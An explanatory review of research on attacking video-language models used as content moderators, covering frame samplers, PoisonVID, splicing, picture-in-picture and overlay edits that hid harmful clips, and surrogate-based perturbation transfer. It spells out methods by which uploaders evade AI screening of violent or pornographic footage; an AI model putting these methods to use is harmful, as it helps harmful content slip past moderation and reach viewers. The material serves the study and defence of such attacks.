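# Black-box attacks on video-language models with surrogate models and paraphrased descriptions of harmful content

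## How video-language models choose frames, and what a black-box attacker can do

A video-language model, or VideoLLM, is a language model that answers questions about a video from a sample of its frames. The answer may be a description, a summary, or a yes or no. Researchers have proposed such models for video search, surveillance analysis and screening uploads to public platforms. An uploader has a reason to interfere with screening, because if the model's answer leaves out a violent scene, no moderator receives an alert and the video stays up.

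In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target model's weights, gradients or internal settings. Instead, the attacker usually prepares the video on a public model, called a surrogate, hoping it will also work on the target. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025, heavily revised in 2026) applies this idea to the component that picks the frames, in an attack called PoisonVID.

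### From video file to answer

A VideoLLM cannot process a whole video. Its vision encoder cuts each frame into patches and converts every patch into a vector called a visual token. *Scaling Video-Language Models to 10K Frames via Hierarchical Differential Distillation* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives 729 tokens as a typical number per frame. At that rate, one minute of video at 24 frames per second produces just over a million tokens, while most language models accept between 4,000 and 128,000. The system therefore has to discard most of the frames before the language model processes the video.

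Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, write the whole pipeline in two lines. For a video $V$ and a question $q$,

$$S = \pi(V, q), \qquad y = h\big(g(V_S),\, q\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the frame sampler, which selects the set of frames $S$ that the VideoLLM receives. The function $g$ covers three steps. The encoder turns the selected frames into visual tokens, a projector maps them into the space that the language model uses for words, and a compression step merges or drops tokens to shorten the sequence. The language model $h$ then combines the remaining visual tokens with the question tokens, a step known as fusion, and generates the answer $y$.

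Harmful footage can drop out of this pipeline in two ways. In an omission, the sampler selects few or no harmful frames. In a signal loss, which Zhu and colleagues call suppression, the sampler selects them, but their content disappears during encoding and compression, so the language model receives roughly what it would from a harmless video. The difference matters to a defender because cleaning up the selected frames cannot help if the harmful ones are not among them.

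Zhu and colleagues group both kinds of failure under "observation-level attacks", which they define as attacks that do not rely on bounded pixel changes. They put PoisonVID in their omission category, and it belongs there, but it does not strictly fit their definition because it relies on a bounded pixel change.

### Samplers that ignore the question

Uniform sampling takes frames at fixed intervals, usually including the first and the last. If a sampler takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a 120-second video, the 31 gaps between them are each about 3.9 seconds long. A harmful 4-second clip anywhere in the video is slightly longer than one gap, so it contributes at least one frame. It contributes two only if its edges fall almost exactly on sampled moments, which happens in about 3% of positions. In all other positions, the language model receives one harmful frame and 31 harmless ones.

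A moderator that samples a fixed number of frames is more likely to miss a short harmful clip in a longer video. With the same 32 frames spread over five minutes, the gap between frames grows to 9.7 seconds, and the sampler misses a randomly placed 4-second clip more than half the time. Cao and colleagues tested shorter videos by inserting 4-second harmful clips into harmless host videos, called carriers, that were a little over two minutes long. Uniform sampling kept 0.92 harmful frames on average, close to what the frame spacing predicts.

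Similarity-based sampling is meant to capture what changes in a video with a limited number of frames. Attack studies usually implement it with Semantic-aware Key-frame Extraction (SKE), from *ShareGPT4Video* (2024). SKE takes one frame every two seconds and keeps the first. It then compares each later frame with the most recent one it kept, using embeddings from the image encoder of CLIP, a public model that maps pictures and text to comparable vectors. SKE keeps the frame if the similarity is below a preset threshold and otherwise skips it as redundant. It always keeps the last frame.

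SKE selects frames without using the question. A four-second clip supplies two candidate frames. SKE probably keeps the first, because the cut from the carrier is a large visual change, but it may drop the second for looking too much like the first. ShareGPT4Video introduced the procedure to thin out videos before GPT-4V captioned them for a training dataset. The paper's own VideoLLM, ShareGPT4Video-8B, samples 16 frames uniformly. SKE is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a family of methods, but results on it should not be presented as results on ShareGPT4Video-8B as released.

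### Prompt-guided sampling

The third family brings in the question. A prompt-guided sampler first draws a dense pool of candidate frames $V_M$, gives each candidate $f_k$ a relevance score $r$ for its match with a query $q'$ derived from the user's question, and keeps the $N$ highest:

$$S_{\text{PGS}}(V, N, q') = \underset{f_k \in V_M}{\operatorname{arg\,Top\text{-}N}}\; r(f_k, q').$$

Samplers usually score frames with CLIP or BLIP, two public models. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. BLIP has a matching head that processes the frame and the text jointly and scores how well they match from 0 to 1. The two models' scores are not directly comparable. In tests by Cao and colleagues, unmodified harmful frames scored about 0.99 with BLIP and about 0.29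 with CLIP against a description of the event. A sampler can still use either score, because it only ranks frames within one video.

This ranking appeals to moderators because a question that names violence should put violent frames at the top, so selecting a short violent clip no longer depends on where the sampling grid falls. However, a plain top-N rule is known to fill the frame budget with near-copies. Cheng and colleagues examined four VideoLLMs and found that around 90% of the attention from the question went to less than 5% of the frames, which closely resembled one another. The three samplers in the PoisonVID experiments each handle this problem differently.

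**DKS** (Differential Keyframe Selection) is the selector that Cheng and colleagues built for their own model, ViLaMP. It goes through the candidate frames from highest to lowest CLIP relevance and selects a frame only if its similarity to every frame already selected is below a threshold $\tau$. It stops at $K$ frames. Four frames of the same assault may therefore yield one or two selections.

Two details complicate the use of DKS as a test case. ViLaMP compresses each frame that DKS passes over into a single token, weighted towards patches that match the question, instead of discarding it. Cao and colleagues replaced only the sampling component of other VideoLLMs, so their results apply to the selector and not to ViLaMP as a whole. They also report that DKS spreads its remaining picks over the timeline once the score-driven pass ends, but the published algorithm has no such step and can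 return fewer than $K$ frames. The difference affects how much an attacker can achieve by lowering a frame's score, because picks spread over the timeline do not depend on the score.

**AKS** comes from Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding*. It takes one candidate per second, scores it with BLIP by default, and adds a term for coverage of the timeline:

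$$\max_{|\mathcal{I}|=M}\; \sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} s(Q, F_t) + \lambda\, c(\mathcal{I}).$$

The first part is the summed relevance of the $M$ chosen frames. The second, $c(\mathcal{I})$, falls when one half of the video holds many more selected frames than the other, and the same applies to quarters and smaller divisions. Solving this exactly is impractical, so AKS approximates it recursively. It compares the average score of the top $M$ frames with the average of all frames. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the top frames stand out and AKS returns them. If not, it splits the video in two, gives each half an equal share of the budget, and repeats the test within each half. With $\lambda = 0$, the scheme reduces to the plain top-N rule. A short clip with very high scores tends to be selected either way, as long as its part of the video has a large enough share of the budget.

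**FRAG** (Frame Selection Augmented Generation; Huang, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) neither penalises redundancy nor rewards coverage. It draws 256 evenly spaced candidate frames and shows each one separately to a full multimodal model, asking whether the image holds enough information to answer the question. The probability of a yes is the frame's score. In most of the paper's tests, FRAG keeps the 32 highest-scoring frames and puts them back in time order. This selection requires 256 passes through a large model before the answering model starts.

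For the two-minute video with its 4-second clip, the rules work out as follows.

| Sampler | Uses the question | Candidate frames from the clip | Rule for keeping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 32 frames | No | 1 or 2 | Position in time |
| SKE | No | 2 | Differs enough from the last frame kept |
| DKS, at 1 frame per second | Yes | 4 | Relevance, minus near-copies |
| AKS | Yes | 4 | Relevance, balanced against coverage |
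| FRAG | Yes | 8 or 9 | Relevance alone |

Prompt-guided frame selection improves accuracy on ordinary questions. Tang and colleagues added AKS to Qwen2-VL at 32 frames and raised its accuracy from 55.5% to 60.5% on LongVideoBench, a test of long-video questions, and from 57.6% to 59.9% on VideoMME, another benchmark. Huang and colleagues report gains of 2 to 4 points on LongVideoBench across five models, but almost no change on videos under a minute long, where 32 evenly spaced frames already capture most of what happens.

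This advantage does not hold for every type of question. In a *KFS-Bench* (2025) comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AKS at 64 frames beat uniform sampling by 5.3 points on the LongVideoBench questions labelled "Single" but lost to it by 2.1 points on those labelled "Multi". Cao and colleagues did not test two newer variants that also choose frames according to the question. *AdaRD-key* (2025) combines relevance and visual diversity in a single objective, and *LENS* (2026) divides the frame budget between close-ups of detail and wider coverage of time.

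### Moderation, and what commercial models do

How much this matters in practice depends on who uses VideoLLMs as moderators and with which sampler. Cao and colleagues write that platforms increasingly use them this way, and Zhu and colleagues make a similar claim. Both groups cite other research papers as support, not a platform's account of its own system. The samplers in deployed moderation systems are also undisclosed. Cao and colleagues call uniform sampling the pipeline that platforms most often run, but their evidence is that most released VideoLLMs use it by default, which doesn't show what platforms run. I would treat the moderation setting as a plausible use that the experiments simulate.

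<br>

Among vendors of commercial models, Google provides better information. Its developer documentation, as of early September 2026, describes two modes for its Gemini models. The default, static mode, extracts one frame per second and spends 66 or 258 tokens on each frame, depending on the resolution setting. Developers can change the frame rate, and Google warns that fast action may lose detail at the default rate. At that rate, a 4-second clip in a two-minute upload would supply four of the 120 frames, so sampling would not miss it, but it would still make up only about 3% of the input, as in the 32-frame example.

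*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced the newer agentic mode on 1 September 2026 for three models, and the documentation has since added Gemini 3.8 Flash. In this mode, the model repeatedly requests particular segments of the video as images, audio or transcript, depending on the prompt, and sets the frame rate. Google claims up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% higher accuracy. It plans to bring the feature to the Gemini app and to "Ask YouTube", which answers viewers' questions about a video and is not a moderation tool.

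Cao and colleagues excluded proprietary models from the PoisonVID paper because technical reports described uniform sampling, and because outsiders can neither inspect nor replace the sampling stage. The first reason is now out of date for Google, which offers frame selection that depends on the prompt. But Google has not published a rule that ranks frames by a relevance score, so nobody can infer from the results on DKS, AKS and FRAG how agentic mode would respond to the same attack.

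### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

A perturbation is a small change to a video's pixel values, with a fixed limit on how much each value can change. Researchers write the change as $\delta$ and the limit as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. PoisonVID uses a limit of 8/255, so no colour value changes by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The footage stays recognisable to a person, which this attacker needs because the upload is meant for people to watch.

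Random changes of that size achieve little, so attackers use gradient-based optimisation to find effective ones. They choose a number to lower, such as a frame's relevance score, and compute its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the number changes with each pixel. They shift the pixels slightly against the gradient, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat. This method needs a score that varies smoothly with the pixels, which CLIP and BLIP both provide. An uploader can therefore use it to lower the score that prompt guidance relies on to find harmful frames. A fixed sampling schedule does not depend on the pixels, so the uploader cannot influence it this way.

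In the white-box setting, an attacker has the target's weights and can compute the gradient on the target itself. A black-box attacker computes it on a surrogate and depends on transfer, which means that an input prepared on one model also works against another. Transfer is not guaranteed, but it is more likely when the models share components. Cao and colleagues point out that developers build prompt-guided samplers from public components such as CLIP, BLIP and small open vision-language models.

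Black-box attackers differ in whether they may query the target. An attacker who can submit many inputs and see the outputs can refine an attack by trial and error, even without gradients. QAIR, a 2021 attack on image search that Cao and colleagues cite as a precedent, uses queries. The PoisonVID attacker cannot query the target while preparing the video. The attacker knows the moderator ranks frames by relevance, but not which sampler or scorer it uses, how many frames it keeps, or how its question is worded. The attacker may insert a harmful clip into a carrier video and perturb that clip, but may not alter the carrier's other frames. Real uploaders probably know a little more, since they can at least see whether a video stays online.

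PoisonVID aims to lower the relevance score of the harmful clip by changing only the uploaded file. The paper's title uses the word "poisoning", which usually refers to tampering with training data, but the attack leaves the training data and the weights alone.

Attacks on VideoLLMs also differ in what the attacker wants:

- An unreported event. The answer omits or misdescribes something that is plainly in the video. This is the goal in PoisonVID, and the rest of the answer can be perfectly accurate.
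- A wrong answer. The attacker wants the model to misread material it has received, for instance to give the wrong label for an action or a false reply to a question.
- Compliance with a request the model should refuse. Here the image or video is a means of getting past the model's safety training, and the harm lies in the text that comes out.

An attacker who wants the model to omit something can succeed by keeping the relevant frames from reaching the answering model, without changing what it would conclude from any frame. To cause a wrong answer or forced compliance, the attacker must get the perturbed input to the model and alter its output. Making the answering model more robust may therefore protect against those two outcomes without preventing omissions.

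## Hiding harmful footage without a surrogate model

An uploader can hide harmful footage from a VideoLLM with ordinary video edits and no surrogate model. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) spliced a harmful clip into a longer video, shrank it into a corner, or laid it half-transparently over the whole frame. Across five VideoLLMs, the models wrongly answered about nine times in ten that the harmful content was absent. Four of the five authors later wrote the PoisonVID paper, which uses the splicing attack as its main baseline.

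### Three weaknesses and the edits that exploit them

Cao and colleagues trace the failures to three weaknesses in how VideoLLMs process video, and they built one attack around each.

Sparse frame sampling leaves most of a video unchecked. The frame replacement attack replaces a few seconds at a random point in a harmless video with a harmful clip. The sampler may then pick only one frame from the clip, or none.

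Token compression loses spatial detail. In the paper's example, a model turns a frame into a 14 × 14 grid of visual tokens and then reduces it to 7 × 7. The picture-in-picture attack plays the harmful clip in a small window in one corner of every frame, where compression can blend it with the surrounding scene. In the main tests, the window was a fifth of the frame's width and height, or 4% of its area, which is about eight of the 196 original tokens and two of the 49 that remain.

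The third weakness is that visual evidence has too little influence on the answer. Cao and colleagues argue that the language model's output depends mainly on the question and on patterns learned from text, even when the visual tokens show something harmful. Their transparent overlay attack blends the harmful clip across the whole of every frame, at 50% opacity in the main tests, so every sampled frame contains it. They think this weakness also contributes to the other two attacks whenever some harmful content reaches the model.

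These edits need no queries or optimisation because they rely on design choices that many VideoLLMs share. The attacker doesn't need to know how many frames the target samples or how it compresses tokens, but lacks control over the result. With frame replacement, for example, it is left to chance whether the target samples a frame from the clip.

Cao and colleagues require the harmful footage to stay visible to a human, which rules out single-frame flashes and imperceptible changes. Without this rule the test would mean little, because models could fail it by missing things that people can't see either. The paper supports its claim of visibility with example frames, not a test on viewers. The claim is easy to accept for a four-second clip that fills the screen, but less obvious for a half-transparent overlay on a busy scene.

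### What the models missed

The researchers drew 200 carriers at random from LLaVA-Video-178K, a public video dataset, and collected ten harmful clips in each of three categories: violence, crime and pornography. For each attack and category, they paired every carrier with a random clip. They then asked each model whether the video contained that kind of content and recorded the share of "no" answers, which they call the harmfulness omission rate. This rate counts every wrong "no", so it includes signal loss as well as omission.

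The table gives the rate for each model, averaged over the three categories.

| Model | Frame replacement (4 seconds) | Picture-in-picture | Transparent overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B-Qwen | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The abstract reports rates above 90% "in most cases", and 31 of the 45 combinations of attack, model and category exceed that figure. The averages hide some large differences between categories. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO missed 97% of the violent clips in a corner window but only 41% of the pornographic ones, the lowest of the 45 rates. The authors suggest that the LLaVA models do better on pornography because they preserve more spatial detail when encoding images. All five models date from 2024 and have open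 weights, and the researchers lacked the hardware to test anything larger than the 32B model.

Models sometimes answered "yes" without having found the harmful clip. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Cao, Song and colleagues list nine cases in which a model said yes and then had to give the clip's time, its position in the frame and a description. Every time range was wrong, and several lay beyond the end of the video. In one case, the model placed a theft 59 minutes into a video that lasted under two minutes. Many descriptions matched the harmless carrier or nothing in the video, so the omission rate probably understates how often the models failed.

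### How often the sampler misses the clip by chance

Suppose a sampler takes $N$ evenly spaced frames from a video of length $T$, including the first and the last. The gap between neighbouring frames is $g = T/(N-1)$. A clip of length $c$ can start at any point from 0 to $T-c$, and the sampler misses it only if the whole clip fits inside one gap. Each gap has room for starting points over a stretch of length $g-c$, so for a randomly placed clip shorter than the gap,

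$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{(N-1)(g-c)}{T-c}.$$

If the clip is at least as long as the gap, the sampler always catches it.

In a 300-second video with 32 frames, a 4-second clip has about 5.7 seconds of safe starting points in each 9.7-second gap. Over 31 gaps that adds up to 176 of the 296 seconds in which the clip could start, and the sampler misses it 59% of the time. The same formula gives these results for other lengths and frame counts:

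| Video length | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 79% | 52% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 92% | 81% | 59% |
| 10 minutes | 96% | 91% | 80% |

The preprint simulates the same problem with 10,000 random insertions per setting in a 2,000-frame video. With 16 sampled frames, a clip shorter than 6% of the video never appeared in more than one of them. Cao and colleagues cite this result to justify using 4-second clips in videos of about a minute. But a clip can still appear in one frame, and in a one-minute video the 16 frames are exactly four seconds apart, so one of them always shows part of a 4-second clip. The preprint also says that the chance of a complete miss grows exponentially with video length, but by the formula, it rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 100%.

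The sampler missing the harmful clip by chance can explain only part of the results. The videos in the preprint's nine examples run from about a minute and a half to two minutes and 40 seconds, and its overview of models lists 16 frames for ShareGPT4Video. With 16 frames, the sampler would miss a 4-second clip in a two-minute video 52% of the time. If ShareGPT4Video had recognised the clip whenever it received a frame from it, frame replacement would have succeeded about 52% of the time, but it succeeded 98% of the time. For that to happen, the model must have answered "no" in roughly 95% of the videos where it did receive a harmful frame.

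The differences between categories also suggest that frame sampling does not explain every missed clip, without any assumption about frame counts. A sampler that takes frames at fixed intervals should miss violent clips and crime clips equally often. Under frame replacement, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B-Qwen answered "no" to 78% of the crime videos and 100% of the violent ones. Sampling can therefore have hidden the clip in at most about 78% of videos, so in at least about 22% of the violent videos the model received a harmful frame and still answered "no". This bound is approximate because some of the "yes" answers on crime videos may have been lucky guesses.

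More direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who worked only with videos that had already fooled their models. They report that under omission attacks, the harmful clip still filled roughly one of the 32 sampled frames.

Cao and colleagues describe ShareGPT4Video as using keyframe selection, and they also argue from its 98% rate that the small number of frames matters more than the method of choosing them. However, the released model samples frames uniformly, and the paper does not describe adding a keyframe step. Unless the researchers added one, this result can't show whether the number of frames matters more than the selection method.

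### Why models miss footage they receive

Picture-in-picture and transparent overlay put harmful footage in every sampled frame, yet they still succeeded 87% and 89% of the time on average, compared with 97% for frame replacement. Poor sampling therefore can't be the main reason these models fail.

To study the effect of size, the researchers varied the corner window from nothing to the full frame, testing LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 on 50 carriers. The omission rate fell below 20% in all three categories once the window reached half the frame's width and height, a quarter of its area. This is consistent with compression destroying small details, but a larger window also shows the model more harmful footage, so the test does not isolate the effect of compression. Zhu and colleagues tested compression more directly by removing that step, and detection of previously missed videos rose only from 4.8%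 to 11.0%. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video barely responded to larger windows in the main experiments, which went up to 30% of the frame's width and height.

Raising the overlay's opacity from 30% to 70% did not help much either. The omission rate fell slightly for LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B-Qwen and stayed roughly flat for the other three models.

To support the claim that visual evidence has too little influence on the answer, Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 with SigLIP, its image encoder. They used a probe to classify videos from the encoder's output, bypassing the language model. On 100 harmless and 100 harmful videos per category, the encoder and the full model did about equally well on the harmless videos, but the full model did much worse on the harmful ones. The encoder's output therefore contained usable evidence that the full model's answers did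 not reflect.

The paper's comparison is too broad to establish its conclusion that the evidence disappears during fusion. The full model also compresses its visual tokens between the encoder and the language model, so the evidence could be lost there. The good results on harmless videos are weak evidence too, since a model that answered "no" to every question would get all of those right.

Independent work supports the general idea that models can encode visual evidence and then fail to use it. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues built REVEAL, a benchmark that tests whether video-language models use the video at all. They found that models do not reliably encode some visual signals, and that they encode others but override them with prior expectations. The benchmark's five probes include tests of camera motion and of combining information across frames, but none measures how often a model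 overlooks violence or crime.

Some of the failures may have occurred simply because the models don't recognise the harmful clips, even when nothing hides them. The paper does not report how often each model answers "yes" when shown a harmful clip on its own. The window test comes closest to this control. At full size, the harmful clip replaces the carrier entirely, so any remaining misses are failures to recognise the harmful content. LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 missed few clips at that size, but its omission rate for crime fluctuated as the window grew from 60% to 100% of the frame's width and height.

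The other models had no such test. ShareGPT4Video answered "no" at least 90% of the time for every attack and every category, as would a model that almost always says no to such questions. That explanation fits LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO less well, because it missed every video under frame replacement and transparent overlay but flagged 59% of the videos with pornography in a corner window. In the PoisonVID paper, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that recognition before an attack varies by model, and compare each result with the same model's result on unperturbed video.

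### Attempts to reduce the failures

Models still failed when the researchers asked them to describe any violent scenes, although the paper gives no rate for this test. Cao and colleagues also tried sampling more frames, choosing frames by their relevance to the question, and adding a vision-language model to check for harmful content, but omission rates stayed between 71% and 95%. They attribute this to the coarse sampling that has to come before any check. That explains only the failures under frame replacement, because in the other two attacks every frame available to the checker contains the harmful footage.

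The result for relevance-based selection did not hold up in the group's later work. Frame replacement succeeded only 17% of the time on average against FRAG, which ranks frames by relevance alone. Splicing in a short clip is usually not enough against such a sampler, and the uploader also has to lower the clip's relevance score.

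## Image models as surrogates for video models

A black-box attack on a VideoLLM can use a public image model as its surrogate. VideoLLMs typically encode frames as separate images, so the image model can stand in for much of the pipeline.

Researchers first used image models as surrogates to attack video classifiers, which give a whole clip one label. In 2021, Wei, Chen and colleagues proposed I2V ("image to video"), an attack that perturbs every frame until an image model's features for it no longer resemble the original ones. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes FMM-Attack, which Li, Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, as the first attack on VideoLLMs. FMM-Attack is a white-box attack that uses optical flow, a measure of movement between frames, to decide which frames to perturb.

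Huang and colleagues ran both attacks on four VideoLLMs. FMM-Attack turned 15% to 28% of correct answers into wrong ones on the model it had access to, but only 8% to 21% on the other three. The older I2V attack, which used CLIP as its surrogate, turned 32% to 41% of correct answers into wrong ones, although it was designed for classifiers and does not use language. Some of its advantage comes from perturbing every frame.

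### Why perturbations transfer, and why they often fail

Let $L_T$ be a number that rises as the target's output gets worse, and let $\delta$ be a perturbation that the attacker computed on a surrogate. For a small $\delta$,

$$L_T(x+\delta) \approx L_T(x) + \nabla L_T(x)\cdot\delta.$$

Because $\delta$ follows the surrogate's gradient, it harms the target only to the extent that this gradient and $\nabla L_T$ point in similar directions.

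An attack can transfer even if the surrogate is only slightly similar to the target. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the target is equally sensitive to all of them, and the perturbation pushes 51% in the harmful direction and 49% in the opposite one. The net push is only 2% of the maximum, but that is about eight times the 0.26% that random noise of the same size would typically produce, in either direction.

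Gradients agree most when the surrogate and the target contain the same encoder. A perturbation that scrambles the encoder's output in the surrogate then does the same in the target, whatever language model follows it. Shared encoders are common because most multimodal models use one of two types of vision encoder (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024, *Typography Leads Semantic Diversifying*). The gradients of separately trained encoders can also agree, since similar training data and objectives lead the encoders to rely on similar visual features.

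An attack may fail to transfer even when the surrogate and target use the same type of encoder. Cheng and colleagues tried to make image-language models output one chosen word, which is harder than causing just any wrong answer. With a surrogate from the same encoder family as the target, a standard attack succeeded on 1% to 26% of images, depending on the target. When they varied the image's content while preparing the perturbation, the success rate rose to between 10% and 66%. Varying the image makes it harder for the perturbation to depend on details that matter only to the surrogate.

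That dependence is a form of overfitting, because the optimisation keeps any pixel change that works on the surrogate, whether it exploits a weakness common to many models or a quirk of that one. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this dependence surrogate-specific bias in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. They studied it on four models that match still images with captions: two versions of CLIP with different image encoders, and ALBEF and TCL, which combine image and text features more closely than CLIP does.

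In their tests of a standard gradient attack, perturbations succeeded much less often on models other than the surrogate. Perturbations made on ALBEF, with a limit of 8/255, moved the correct caption out of first place for 92% of images on ALBEF itself, 24% on TCL, and only 11% and 14% on the two CLIP models. Perturbations made on the version of CLIP with a transformer encoder succeeded 70% of the time on that model and 3% on ALBEF.

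To isolate the bias, Yu and colleagues also prepared perturbations on random noise and on the average of all the images in the dataset, neither of which shows anything recognisable. They added these perturbations to real images. The perturbations worked about as well on the CLIP surrogate as those prepared on the real images. They lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, but transferred better to the other version of CLIP. An attack can therefore succeed on its surrogate with almost no information about the picture, and the part of its success that doesn't depend on the picture carries over mainly to related models.

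The researchers' method, DeBias-Attack, uses such a perturbation to estimate the bias, then removes the matching part from each update to the actual perturbation. With ALBEF as the surrogate, this correction raised the success rate from 57% to 70% on one CLIP model and from 59% to 71% on the other. On TCL, the tested model most closely related to ALBEF, the success rate fell from 93% to 92%. This one-point drop means little, because the paper's main results give 98% for what appears to be the same setting, though a small loss on TCL would fit the explanation.

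DeBias-Attack also changes a word in the caption, but an uploader can't change a moderator's question. A text-only attack in the same comparison succeeded about 30% of the time on the CLIP models, more than twice as often as the standard image attack. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence of what pixel changes could achieve alone. The paper's direct check of the mechanism also provides little support. The correction is meant to move the perturbation towards the target's gradient, but for the CLIP models, the average cosine between the two was only about 0.001, so they were almost at right angles.

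### How I2V-MLLM works

Huang and colleagues designed an attack, I2V-MLLM, to transfer between VideoLLMs. Its main surrogate is BLIP-2, an image-language model with an image encoder and a projector called the Q-Former. The Q-Former condenses the encoder's output and aligns it with text. The attacker never queries the target or uses its weights.

The attack first divides the video into short segments and takes the first frame of each, giving $K$ key frames $X$. It then looks for perturbed versions $X_{adv}$ that minimise

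$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_V + \lambda_2\big(\mathcal{L}_{P_v} + \mathcal{L}_{P_{v2t}}\big),$$

where the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the encoder's part against the projector's. Every term is an average cosine similarity, so minimising the sum pushes pairs of vectors apart.

The term $\mathcal{L}_V$ works on the image encoder, which turns each key frame into $N$ patch vectors. Averaging these over time gives one vector for each of the $N$ patch positions, and averaging them over the patches gives one for each of the $K$ frames. With $F_i$ standing for the $i$-th of these $N+K$ vectors,

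$$\mathcal{L}_V = \frac{1}{N+K}\sum_{i=1}^{N+K} \cos\big(F_i(X),\, F_i(X_{adv})\big).$$

Lowering it makes the encoder's summary of the perturbed video, in both space and time, unlike its summary of the original.

$\mathcal{L}_{P_v}$ makes the same comparison between the original and perturbed frames after the projector. $\mathcal{L}_{P_{v2t}}$ compares the perturbed frames with text instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{P_{v2t}} = \frac{1}{N_1 N_2}\sum_{n=1}^{N_1}\sum_{m=1}^{N_2} \cos\big(P_n(X_{adv}),\, t_m\big).$$

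The $P_n$ are the projector's $N_1$ visual features, and the $t_m$ are $N_2$ text features from captions that correctly describe the video. GPT-4o-mini wrote the captions by turning each question and its answer into a sentence, such as "The man is eating." This term is closest to what an uploader needs against a prompt-guided sampler, because it reduces the match between footage and its description.

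The attacker doesn't know which frames the target will sample, so perturbing only the key frames would leave many sampled frames untouched. I2V-MLLM therefore copies each key frame's perturbation onto the rest of its segment. In the main tests, key frames made up 30% of the video, so each perturbation covered three or four consecutive frames. Frames that close together usually look alike, which helps explain why a direct copy works.

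### Results on four VideoLLMs

The targets were Chat-UniVi, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, all built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. The main tests used MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, two sets of questions about everyday videos, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer matched the reference. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions that the target model answered correctly on the original video and incorrectly on the perturbed one.

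The table gives the ASR on MSVD-QA. The "direct attack" is the researchers' modified version of FMM-Attack, which perturbs every frame that the surrogate samples.

| Attack and surrogate | Chat-UniVi | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat | Video-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack, on the target itself (white-box) | 56% | 52% | 69% | 64% |
| Direct attack, average from the other three VideoLLMs | 9% | 15% | 9% | 22% |
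| I2V, on CLIP | 32% | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| I2V-MLLM, on BLIP-2 | 48% | 46% | 63% | 75% |

The direct attack overfits to its surrogate, with an average ASR of 60% on that model and 14% on other VideoLLMs. I2V-MLLM averaged 57.98% without access to any target. On MSRVTT-QA, the four rates in its results average 60.76%, compared with 61.4% for the white-box attack. The abstract instead gives 58.26%, including in the version that Huang and colleagues published at AAAI 2026.

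The white-box comparison makes I2V-MLLM look stronger than it is. On Video-LLaMA, it beat the white-box attack by 11 points, even though an attacker with full access could have run I2V-MLLM's procedure on the target itself. The white-box figures therefore measure one particular attack, not the most that an attacker with full access could achieve.

ASR also includes answers that change for no systematic reason. When Huang and colleagues tried FMM-Attack perturbations from VideoChat on Video-LLaMA, 21% of the correct answers became wrong. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 53.8% to 54.1%, so a similar number of wrong answers must have become right. They report no control with random noise, so it is unclear how much of I2V-MLLM's ASR comes from such instability.

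The drop in accuracy is a better guide than the ASR because it offsets answers that change from right to wrong with those that change from wrong to right. On MSVD-QA, I2V-MLLM cut accuracy from 61% to 35% on Chat-UniVi, from 49% to 29% on LLaVA-NeXT-Video, from 60% to 26% on VideoChat and from 54% to 17% on Video-LLaMA. These drops are large, but the effect can be smaller than the ASR suggests. On MSRVTT-QA, Chat-UniVi's accuracy fell from 39.6% to 28.4%, a relative drop of 28%, while the ASR was 48%.

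### Where the transfer comes from

When the perturbations were not copied across segments, the average ASR on MSVD-QA was 33%, slightly below the older I2V attack. Copying them directly raised it to 58%. Blending the perturbations of neighbouring key frames gave 53%, and shifting them to follow movement in the video gave 43%. Huang and colleagues suggest that blending dilutes the perturbation and that following movement distorts it.

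The surrogate's similarity to the target probably matters a great deal too. I2V-MLLM averaged 69% on VideoChat and Video-LLaMA but 47% on the other two models. Huang and colleagues tracked how far the features of BLIP-2 and each target drifted from the originals during optimisation, and found correlations above 0.90 for all four targets. This is unsurprising, since any two measures that move steadily in the same direction will correlate. But for VideoChat and Video-LLaMA the correlation was exactly 1, which suggests that both models reuse BLIP-2's encoder, although the paper doesn't say so. If they do, an attacker with BLIP-2 has white-box access to an important part of them, and 47% is a better estimate for targets with unfamiliar encoders.

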